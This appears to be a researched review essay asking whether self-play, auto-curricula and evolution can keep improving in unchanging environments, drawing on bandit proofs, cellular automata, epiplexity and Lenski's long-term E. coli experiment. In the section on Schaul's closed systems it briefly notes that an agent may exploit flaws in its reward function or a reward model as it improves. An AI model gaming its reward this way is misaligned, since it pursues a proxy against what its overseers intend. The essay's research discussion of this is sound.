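# Does continued capability growth in self-play and auto-curricula depend on a changing environment?

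## What counts as a changing environment, and what counts as a stall?

Self-play and auto-curricula are training methods in which a machine learner's challenges arise from the training itself. For example, when a chess program plays against copies of itself, the opponent gets better as the program does, so nobody has to write harder exercises for it. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, and researchers have since applied the idea to simulated worlds and language models. People disagree about whether such a learner can keep improving when nothing outside it changes, partly because they use "changing environment" and "keeps improving" in several different senses.

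Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually stored in a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment by two main functions, one giving the probability of each next state after an action and the other giving the reward. The environment is stationary if neither function changes over time. A slot machine with constant odds is stationary, even though it pays out at random.

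*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The term "autocurriculum" comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning, normally written by people. An autocurriculum is a sequence that arises by itself when several learners adapt to one another. Leibo and colleagues wanted a way around what researchers called the "problem problem", the labour of building ever more environments by hand.

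Unsupervised environment design (UED) automates that work. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a navigation task. An algorithm then chooses the settings to suit the current learner. Random settings rarely produce anything like a maze. An algorithm rewarded for the learner's failures does worse, because it can wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore added a second agent and rewarded the algorithm for the gap between the second agent's score and the learner's. This gap estimates regret, the difference between the best achievable score in an environment and the learner's score there. The algorithm gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail in it. As the learner masters easy mazes, the algorithm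 has to find harder ones that the second agent can still solve.

### Three ways of meeting something new

A learner can face new challenges because its environment changes regardless of what it does. Khetarpal and colleagues call this kind of change "passive" and give the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening.

Responsive change results from the learner's own progress. Examples include an opponent that adapts to the learner's latest strategy and a maze-builder that raises the difficulty after each success. Khetarpal and colleagues class this as "active" change, and they also allow for hybrids of active and passive change.

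A learner can also keep meeting new situations in an environment that never changes. A chess player reaches positions that no one has seen before, even though the rules stay the same. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, count even NetHack as "static". The layout of this dungeon game differs in every session, but the parameters behind the layout, and the values they can take, stay the same throughout training.

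These cases are easy to confuse, since a learner that improves will reach deeper levels of a dungeon and face harder monsters "because of its own progress". One check is to put the learner as it was at the start of training into the environment as it is now. If it meets the same challenges as it did then, as it would in the dungeon, the environment has not changed. If the challenges are different, the next question is whether they would have changed even if the learner had never improved. The traffic would have, but the self-play opponent changes only because the learner improves.

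### Where the boundary lies

In a game with several players the reward for a move depends on the other players' moves too. Khetarpal and colleagues write what a single learner faces as an average over those moves. For one opponent it is

r(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

where s is the state, a is the learner's action, b is the opponent's action and π(b | s) is the probability that the opponent plays b. The function r(s, a, b) belongs to the game and stays fixed. If the opponent's policy π also stays fixed, the learner has an ordinary stationary problem and can treat the opponent as part of the furniture. Once the opponent learns, π moves and the average moves with it. The same holds for the probabilities of the next state.

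Rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, is a simple example of the effect. Against an opponent who always throws rock, paper scores +1 a round. If the opponent switches to scissors after round 1,000, paper scores −1 a round and the best move becomes rock, even though the rules haven't changed.

The problem becomes stationary again if the description of the state includes the opponent's current habit, because paper always earns +1 against a rock-thrower and −1 against a scissors-thrower. Adding the round number instead would have the same effect. Khetarpal and colleagues state the general result that any environment whose rewards and transitions vary with time is equivalent to a fixed environment whose full state includes the time, which the learner does not observe.

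Whether an environment is changing therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, so two people can disagree about whether anything changed in the same training run without either being wrong. The question is still meaningful, because the learner usually cannot see its opponent's network and encounters each round number only once. Including them in the description of the environment therefore gives the learner little to practise on.

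To keep the question answerable, we can define the environment as the rules of the game or simulator and treat opponents and task generators separately. Chess under self-play then has a stationary environment and an opponent that changes in response to the learner. Similarly, in UED the simulator and its range of settings are fixed, while the choice of settings responds to the learner. Jiang and colleagues would still call the simulator static because, in their view, it can only offer experiences from the domain its designers built it to cover, no matter who picks the levels.

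### What can grow, and how growth can stop

Artificial-life researchers, who study evolution in software and other artificial media, have argued for decades about what endless evolution would look like. *Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports on a 2015 workshop in York that concluded there is more than one interesting kind. The participants distinguished the ongoing appearance of new adaptations from the ongoing growth of complexity. One of them, Emily Dolson, argued that a population has to change before it can produce anything new, and has to produce new things before its most complex members can become more complex. Each step is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it. Another participant, Alastair Channon, pointed out that new adaptive traits can evolve for ever without the result being interesting, as happens with strings of bits in a setting that favours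 longer strings.

Capability needs a separate definition, and Jiang and colleagues offer a workable one based on a set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A reaches a threshold of performance on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task where B reaches it. The measure has to come from outside the training loop, because in a symmetric game a learner scores about even against a current copy of itself throughout training, whether or not it is improving.

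The best-known formal definition in this area concerns novelty. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The things may be policies, designs or proofs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are then:

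- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With the observer's knowledge frozen at any point, something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given future item easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use a television set to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A screen of random static is learnable, but it shows nothing new once the observer has grasped the statistics of the noise. A set that someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels stays novel, but the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness depends on the observer as much as on the system. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, while a mouse can learn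 nothing from its output and a far superior intelligence finds nothing surprising in it.

The definition also allows for a time limit. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the network. They count it as open-ended with a horizon of roughly one month.

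Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not require improvement. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could endlessly produce novel and learnable policies without ever acquiring information that helps it perform better. The objection seems right, so evidence that a system meets the definition does not by itself show that its capability is growing.

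One way growth can fail is a plateau, where measured ability stops rising for good while training continues. The learner may have mastered everything on offer, or it may have plenty left to learn but be stuck in a mediocre strategy or out of network capacity. These causes need different remedies. One way to tell some of them apart, based on David Ackley's proposal at the York workshop, is to raise physical limits such as memory or population size and see whether the highest ability reached also rises.

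In cycling, strategies keep changing without lasting gain, as when rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock. A cycling system looks active when observed only briefly. In collapse, the range of tasks or behaviours shrinks, and ability often falls afterwards. For example, a maze-builder rewarded for the learner's failures settles on unsolvable mazes, which leaves the learner with nothing to practise on.

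### Noughts and crosses, solitaire and Go

Noughts and crosses has 5,478 reachable positions, or 765 ignoring rotations and reflections. A learner can store the best move for each position, after which it never loses, and two such players always draw. Suppose its opponents then keep changing, with different opponents falling for different traps. The learner may have to keep adjusting to win as often as possible, but it is still choosing among moves in the same few thousand positions, so the changing opponents add almost nothing to what it can do.

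Go's rules are just as fixed and not much longer. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the rules of play, apart from scoring, in one paragraph: players take turns to place stones, connected stones with no empty point beside them come off the board, and no move may recreate an earlier position. The paper also gives the exact number of legal positions on the standard 19 × 19 board, about 2 × 10^170, which is too many for any learner to store a best move for each. Leibo and colleagues accordingly expect self-play in small games to settle near an equilibrium, but they judge that it does seem to keep producing innovations in Go and chess.

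Size is only part of the explanation. Leibo and colleagues describe a solitaire version of Go in which a single player places black stones on the same grid to surround as much territory as possible. The grid allows 2^361 arrangements of black stones, around 5 × 10^108, yet the game is quickly solved by lining the edge of the board. The solitaire game lacks learnable information, meaning structure that a learner with limited size and computing time can absorb and reuse. Adding a white player supplies that structure. The comparison leaves open whether the second player matters because it adapts or because its presence makes the fixed game richer.

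### Three rival claims

The strong claim is that a learner with a fixed set of rules will stall without outside change, even if it has adaptive opponents. Jiang and colleagues come close to this when they argue that growing generality requires exploration beyond any static source of data. Their running example is a virtual assistant that trained on a fixed body of conversations and goes out of date as products, events and language change. That is a different failure from ceasing to gain ability. Their more general argument is that an environment the agent has already mastered "offers nothing more to learn". This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how long mastery takes. An agent may master noughts and crosses in minutes, while mastering Go may take longer than anyone will ever train an agent.

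Hughes and colleagues make a related forecast about foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, that train on passively collected data. They expect improvement from scale alone to "soon plateau". They reason that a model can learn from a fixed dataset only if the dataset is learnable, and that an observer who has learned it too will eventually stop being surprised. The forecast does not cover models that also learn from their own attempts at tasks. It also does not carry over to fixed environments, because a player who improves at a game with fixed rules produces different games, while the examples in a dataset stay the same. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers.

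A weaker claim is that continued growth requires only responsive change. The rules may stay the same, but something in the learner's surroundings has to react to its progress. Leibo and colleagues explain that when an opponent adapts, the learner's old strategy loses value, so the learner has to try new things to keep its rewards up. They add that fresh challenges are not guaranteed, since the dynamics may cycle. Responsive change could therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

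The rival claim is that a fixed world can sustain continued growth if it is rich enough. Taylor and colleagues report that Nathaniel Virgo presented a version of this claim in York as a hypothesis worth taking seriously. He attributed open-endedness to the fitness landscape, the map from each possible organism to its reproductive success, and suggested that changing environments and coevolution might not be necessary. Evolution in a computer may instead need a larger search space with many different solutions that small steps can reach, along with larger populations, weaker selection and more computing time. Zhu and Van Roy have since constructed a fixed environment in which useful information never runs out.

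A system that kept gaining ability under fixed rules with only adaptive opponents would count against the strong claim. A solitary learner that did the same with no opponent or task generator would count against the weaker claim. The rival claim would be doubtful if learners regularly stalled when they still had plenty to learn in their worlds, and started improving again only when something changed. None of these tests can be conclusive, because no finite run shows that growth is endless. The York participants suggested claims of the form "this measure rose without limit up to such a time". A change may also speed up learning without being necessary for it, and with a fixed amount of computing time it is hard to tell whether the change was necessary or only helped learning happen faster.

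## Can learning continue forever in an environment that never changes?

No training run can settle this question, but a mathematical proof can if the environment is simple enough to analyse. Zhu and Van Roy give such a proof for a bandit, the simplest environment in reinforcement learning. A bandit has no states, so the learner picks an action, receives a reward and then faces the same choice again, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Researchers call the actions "arms", after the one-armed bandit. A parameter θ contains everything the learner doesn't know about the environment, such as the average payout of each machine. θ never changes, and there is no opponent or task generator.

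### Counting useful information

Rising rewards are a poor sign of continued learning, since a learner in a generous environment can earn a lot while knowing very little. Zhu and Van Roy instead ask how much a learner has to know to earn a given reward. They call this quantity the bit-equivalent. For an expected reward of ρ it is

B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

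where I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, or how much the choice of action reveals about the environment. Suppose that one of two slot machines always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing at random earns 0.5 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which machine is good, which is one bit, or 0.69 in the units Zhu and Van Roy use (nats, each worth about 1.44 bits).

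They call an environment open-ended if some learner can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows at least in proportion to T. The learner must therefore keep gaining useful knowledge at a steady rate. Unlike the definition by Hughes and colleagues, this one does not depend on an outside observer, and it ties learning to performance. It is also strict, because a learner whose useful knowledge grows forever but at an ever slower rate does not qualify.

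### Why ordinary bandits fail the test

When the number of arms is finite, the bit-equivalent of any reward is limited by the information needed to name one arm. With a thousand arms, that is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This limit holds however much information the learner takes in. If payouts are exact real numbers without noise, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits, but the learner can use them only to choose an arm.

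In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The learner only has to find the d unknown weights, even if there are infinitely many actions. After a while it is only measuring the same weights more precisely, and because of the noise, each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many observations. Zhu and Van Roy show that the total information gained over T steps grows no faster than d log T.

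Gaussian-process bandits have infinitely many unknowns. The reward is an unknown function of the action over a bounded region, and similar actions usually earn similar rewards. Under the standard assumptions, this function is a sum of infinitely many patterns whose typical sizes shrink fast enough to have a finite total. Once the learner has estimated the large patterns, the remaining ones are too small to stand out from the noise, so the rate at which it gains information falls towards zero.

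A bandit with infinitely many independent arms also fails. After T rounds the learner has tried at most T arms, so specifying which is best takes at most log T nats. The learner can still improve if the payouts come from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, because there is always a better arm to find. But the search gets slower, and finding a new best arm makes the old one useless.

### A fixed environment that never runs out

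Zhu and Van Roy's "insatiable" bandit avoids this problem because the rewards from separate discoveries add up. It works like an endless row of switches. In each round, the learner turns on any finite number of them, and each switch i that is on adds θ_i to the reward. The values θ_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and they never change. The learner sees only the total, with some noise.

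Turning on an unknown switch costs 1 on average, but about 16% of the switches have positive values. A learner who knew which ones they were could turn on only those. Its average gain for each switch it knew about, whether on or off, would be

E[max(θ_i, 0)] = φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point.

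That action amounts to a yes or no for each switch, with a yes probability p of about 0.159, so it carries −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), or about 0.44 nats, per switch. This is an upper bound on the bit-equivalent, because a learner might be able to earn the same reward with less information. Zhu and Van Roy also prove a lower bound of 2 nats per unit of expected reward. For example, a learner can earn an expected reward of 100 by knowing the signs of the first 1,201 switches, which takes about 525 nats, so the bit-equivalent of that reward is between 200 and 525 nats. Ten times the reward would take roughly ten times the information, and the reward has no maximum.

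Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here. In each round it draws a value of θ from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that value were true. The draw makes about 16% of the infinitely many untried switches positive, so the method tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once, which isn't a legal action. Limiting the method to the first M switches makes the action legal, but each untried switch then reduces the reward by about 0.16 on average, so the expected reward falls without limit as M grows.

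Keeping M fixed at a moderate size avoids these losses but causes a plateau. A learner restricted to the first 1,000 switches has 2^1,000 possible actions, so the bit-equivalent of its rewards cannot exceed 1,000 × log 2, or 693 nats. Its expected reward levels off at about 83, even though infinitely many profitable switches remain further along the row.

The learner can keep improving if it keeps widening the window of switches it explores. Zhu and Van Roy divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In each period the learner applies Thompson sampling to the first m switches, where m is a small fixed fraction of the period's length. For long periods, the main loss of reward from exploring grows with m², while the gain grows with m times the period's length. If the fraction is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss. Expected total reward then grows in proportion to T², and the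 2-nat lower bound implies that the average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to T. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The result shows that neither the strong claim, that learning needs outside change, nor the weaker claim, that it needs at least responsive change, holds universally. The widening window is itself a changing curriculum, but it depends only on the round number, and a beginner placed in the environment at round one million would find the same switches with the same values. For learning to continue, the part of the environment that the learner tries to master has to grow.

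The proof covers only bandits, and Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with states to future work. They also set the schedule of learning targets by hand, and they warn that this may make such methods fragile in practice. The learner also needs unlimited memory, because the counting argument that limits a fixed window applies equally to a learner that can store only a finite number of nats. Since the switches are independent, knowing the first thousand doesn't help the learner predict the next one. The learner keeps adding to a list of facts, which is less than most people mean by growing capability.

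A variant with bounded rewards makes that gap clearer. Zhu and Van Roy pass the total through an S-shaped function so that the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the environment remains open-ended. Reaching an expected reward of 0.99 takes at least 7.8 nats of information, and reaching 0.9999 takes at least 17. The useful information keeps growing at a steady rate, while the reward approaches 1 so slowly that it would look like a plateau.

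### Finite systems must repeat themselves

Real computers have finite memory, so they cannot keep reaching new states forever. A deterministic system with N possible states must return to an earlier state within N steps. If nothing enters from outside, it then repeats the same sequence of states forever. The longest it can run before repeating is its Poincaré recurrence time. The argument applies to an entire self-play run, including the network, the stored games and the pseudo-random number generator.

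The argument is almost useless as a forecast, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a modern training run uses vastly more memory than that. Repetition also doesn't imply a loss of ability, since a program that has learned to play perfectly can repeat itself without getting worse.

The argument does suggest looking at parts of a system, because a part that receives influences from outside can go on longer than it could alone. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, tested this with elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a complete rule and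 there are 256 rules. Adams and colleagues called one row the "organism" and let its rule vary over time in three ways:

- State-dependent: a second row, the "environment", runs under a fixed rule. At each step the program compares how often each neighbourhood occurs in the two rows. Where one is at least as common in the organism as in the environment, the program flips the corresponding bit of the organism's rule.
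- Environment-driven: the environment has eight cells, and their current values directly become the organism's next rule.
- Random: each bit of the organism's rule flips with a probability of one half at every step.

A run counted as open-ended if the organism's states or rules went longer without repeating than the recurrence time of an isolated row of the same width, and if no fixed rule could produce the organism's sequence of states in such a row. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions. In the state-dependent case, the organism and environment were equally wide.

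| Width of organism | State-dependent | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 cells | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 cells | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 cells | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 cells | 1.06 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Adams and colleagues concluded that state-dependent change performed best and was the only mechanism that scaled. Its success rate did not collapse as the organism grew, and it rose with the size of the environment, reaching 5.34% for a seven-cell organism in an environment two and a half times as wide. They found no open-ended runs for eight-cell organisms under either of the other mechanisms. Their conclusion depends on this trend, because environment-driven change did better at every organism width up to six cells.

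The trend partly reflects the experiment's design. In the environment-driven case, the environment always had eight cells, so its patterns soon repeated, while the recurrence time that the organism had to exceed doubled with each added cell. More importantly, the definition excludes fixed rules, so the experiment only compares kinds of change and provides no evidence that change is necessary. In the state-dependent case, the organism and its environment together form a finite system with fixed rules, so their combined states must eventually repeat.

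The experiment also differs considerably from self-play. The runs produced patterns, but the organism had no task to improve at. It never influenced its environment, whereas a self-play learner constantly changes its opponent. Adams and colleagues expected such feedback to produce richer behaviour but did not test it.

### Growth that no algorithm can predict

The recurrence argument does not apply to a system with infinitely many possible states, such as an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) asked what endless growth in complexity would require in such a system if a fixed, computable rule determines its state at every moment.

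A program that prints every string of 0s and 1s in order will keep producing strings more complex than any before, by some measures, but few people would call it creative. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore defined a strong form of open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new maximums and never falls far below earlier ones, and chose measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, is roughly the length of the program that describes an object's regular structure without its random details.

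There is a proof that strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability. In the proof's model, a state is adapted if a short program can work out the environment from it, and undecidability means that no algorithm can correctly identify all the times at which the system is adapted. If such an algorithm existed, one fixed program could compute any adapted time from its position in the list of adapted times. The program stays the same length however large the position is, and the digits of most large numbers have no pattern. Infinitely many adapted times would therefore contain hardly more structure than the early ones, which strong open-ended evolution rules out.

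Hernández-Orozco and colleagues treat a fixed environment as a special case of a changing one. Whether or not the environment changes, learning can continue forever only if no algorithm can predict every adaptation to it. Meeting this condition does not guarantee endless learning, and the condition cannot be used to test a real training run, because every question about a finite deterministic system is decidable in principle.

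López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) drew on both lines of work in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. A random Boolean network consists of nodes that are on or off and update by randomly chosen logical rules. The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, running each for a million steps, and gave high scores to networks that spent long spells in several different repeating patterns. Ordinary deterministic networks settled into one pattern and scored close to zero. Randomly mutating the rules also did poorly, while more structured changes did better. For example, switching between a few complete sets of rules worked best in evenly wired, sparsely connected networks, but it scored almost nothing when the wiring was uneven and the nodes updated at irregular times. The ranking partly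 follows from the choice of measure, because the score is designed to give zero to both a single pattern and pure noise. López-Díaz and colleagues present the score as a sign of recurring novelty, not as a complete test of open-endedness.

### Where the new information comes from

AlphaZero learned chess from its rules and self-play, without any human games, and ended up with superhuman skill and megabytes of information in its network. This result counts against another objection, that a closed loop cannot teach a learner anything because no information enters it. Information theory appears to support the objection. Under the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase what they reveal about their source. A short program containing the rules of chess and a learning algorithm can also generate a whole self-play run, so the run's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest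 program that outputs it, is small.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the conflict to a hidden assumption. Both theories imagine an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already contain every consequence. For anyone else, working out the consequences takes effort and yields something new. They define a measure for such limited observers, called epiplexity. Among all programs P that can run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

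|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the data and P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data once one has the program. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random to the observer.

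Epiplexity gives a precise meaning to learnable information: it measures how much structure an observer can find in data within the time limit. A million coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns equal odds to every sequence. A million alternating 0s and 1s are low in both. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs, most simply by taking the area between a model's loss (prediction error) curve and its final loss. By this measure, a model that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of structure.

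They demonstrated the effect with the same kind of cellular automata that Adams and colleagues used. A language model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, the results looked random and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, its loss fell slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. Each rule takes up eight bits and never changes, and all three require the same amount of computation. A fixed rule can therefore generate a lot of learnable information, but many fixed rules don't.

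How much there is to learn from a fixed environment depends on the learner's computing power. In a second experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better, probably by learning how recurring shapes move and collide. Above a threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned to simulate the rule itself. Likewise, a player who could search the entire game of chess would have nothing to learn from playing it. Finzi and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be rare for natural data at realistic levels of computing power.

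A fixed dataset imposes another limit. For data that follow the usual scaling laws, the epiplexity available to a learner approaches a ceiling as its computing power grows without limit. A larger dataset raises that ceiling, but less than proportionally. A fixed environment, unlike a dataset, can keep supplying fresh data, but how much this can increase epiplexity is unproven. Finzi and colleagues show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth in the size of the data.

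High epiplexity does not guarantee useful skills either. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting the final position before the moves gave higher epiplexity than the usual order. These models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Other researchers have started to apply the idea to training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation of epiplexity that a model can optimise directly. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses epiplexity to study plateaus in language-model self-play.

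### What a closed system needs

Learnable information doesn't help a learner that never finds it or is rewarded for something else. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold. A closed system has no inputs or outputs. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot give it feedback, so the agent has to learn from an internal proxy such as a reward function.

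The first condition is feedback that is informative enough to learn from and stays aligned with what the observer wants. Nothing inside the system can correct flawed feedback, and a flaw in the reward function may become easier to exploit as the agent improves. The second condition is coverage. The agent's own behaviour determines which data it sees, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not ensure this, because a reward for the right behaviour has no effect until the agent first tries it. The third condition is enough memory and computing power.

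Schaul illustrates the idea with a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven as of 2024. The system contains an agent, software that checks proofs, a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It may also add lemmas it invents to the store. The agent could learn to break hard theorems into reusable pieces and prove more and more of the collection, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

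In this example, the only thing that changes outside the agent is the store of results, which the agent fills itself. The proof checker solves most of the feedback problem, and Schaul acknowledges that this makes mathematics an unusually easy case. Coverage is still a problem, because the agent might keep collecting points for easy theorems without inventing the lemmas that the hard one needs.

Schaul's position paper does not offer a proof. It bases its claim that the conditions are sufficient on the record of reinforcement learning, in which fairly simple methods have solved hard problems once they had enough experience and computing power. Schaul also sets aside the third condition by assuming that memory and computing power keep growing. The recurrence argument does not apply to a system whose memory keeps growing, but someone has to keep adding hardware to such a system.

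Schaul argues that current training methods for language models do not meet the first two conditions. Predicting the next word gives reliable feedback but cannot guide a model beyond its training data. Human ratings come from outside the system, so it is no longer closed, and a reward model trained on stored ratings can be exploited. Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", each with its own dependable scoring rule, instead of looking for one score that covers everything. The agent could invent and select these games itself, but Schaul notes that the larger game of inventing and selecting games has no well-defined score. He leaves open whether a substitute, such as the agent's rate of progress, would keep the games varied and aligned with the observer's aims.

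## Does biological evolution stop when the environment is held constant?

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain and gave them all the same constant conditions. Every 24 hours, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium at 37°C. The medium contains a small amount of glucose, which limits how much the bacteria can grow. They must multiply a hundredfold to make up for the dilution, which takes about 6.6 doublings, so a year covers roughly 2,400 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later to compete directly against their descendants.

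Many biologists presumed that such populations would eventually run out of ways to improve. In the usual picture, evolution climbs a fixed fitness landscape until it reaches a peak and then stops. The experiment tests this picture over tens of thousands of generations.

### Two curves

In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, measured as the ratio of the two growth rates when both grow in the same flask, and t is the number of generations:

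- Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

In the hyperbola, the fraction t / (t + 4431) approaches 1 as the number of generations, t, grows, so fitness levels off at 1.70 times that of the ancestor. Half of the total gain comes in the first 4,431 generations. The power law has no ceiling, but once t is large, doubling it raises fitness by only about 7%, since 2^0.095 ≈ 1.07.

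| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Under the power law, fitness would reach twice the ancestral level after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. It would reach three times the ancestral level after about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years.

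The curves are hard to tell apart early on, so Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, measured the change in fitness between generations 40,000 and 60,000. They ran over 1,100 competitions with samples from nine populations. They left out the other three because two no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably and the third had evolved to eat something else in the medium. Every sample competed against a strain derived from one of the populations at generation 40,000. This strain was much closer in fitness to the samples than the ancestor was, so each competition could run for three days, long enough for small differences to show.

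All nine populations improved, by 5.1% on average. The hyperbola had predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The observed gain exceeded the power law's prediction by a marginally significant amount. Three populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the normal rate, which speeds up adaptation. Without them, the average gain is still about 4.7%.

These results rule out a ceiling at 1.70, but not a higher one. A curve that levels off at three times ancestral fitness could look much like the power law for the first 60,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues report that extrapolating the power law over millions of generations gives growth rates that some bacteria already achieve under ideal conditions, so the predicted rates are physically possible. The power law must eventually fail, though, because no cell can divide arbitrarily fast.

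Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski explain the shape of the curve by deriving a power law from a model with two features that researchers had observed in the flasks. Bacteria carrying different useful mutations compete with one another, so many of those mutations are lost. A useful mutation also tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. This second effect varies between populations. The population Ara+1 had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000 and should have had the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5%, the least of all. Lenski and colleagues infer that it is stuck in a region of the fitness landscape with fewer opportunities to improve.

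### How constant is the flask?

The researchers control the medium, the temperature and the timetable, but not the other bacteria around each cell. Cells release by-products that other cells can use, which can allow lineages with different habits to coexist. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, Mahadevan and Fisher (2024) point out that coexisting lineages have emerged even in this experiment, whose designers chose simple conditions to prevent such interactions. They also note that new mutations kept succeeding at an undiminished rate long after fitness gains had slowed.

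When bacteria compete only for glucose, the faster-growing strain wins whoever its rivals are. The fitness landscape stays fixed, so this competition alone doesn't count as a changing environment. By-products do change the landscape, because a mutation that helps a cell live on them gives no advantage until another lineage produces them. This is responsive change, caused by the population's own evolution.

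Lenski and colleagues acknowledge these interactions but doubt that they explain the measured gains. The low glucose level keeps the bacteria sparse and their by-products dilute. More importantly, such interactions should favour mutations that help a cell compete with its current neighbours, and there is no reason those mutations should also produce steady gains against a strain from thousands of generations earlier.

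This argument depends on fitness being transitive, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A by a predictable margin. If the relationship were like rock-paper-scissors, each generation could beat the one before it without the population gaining on its ancestor. An earlier study of one population found no significant departures from transitivity in hundreds of competitions. Lenski and colleagues also compared their results at generation 60,000 with predictions based on competitions against the original ancestor. The results and predictions were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), and the predictions were too low for four populations and too high for five.

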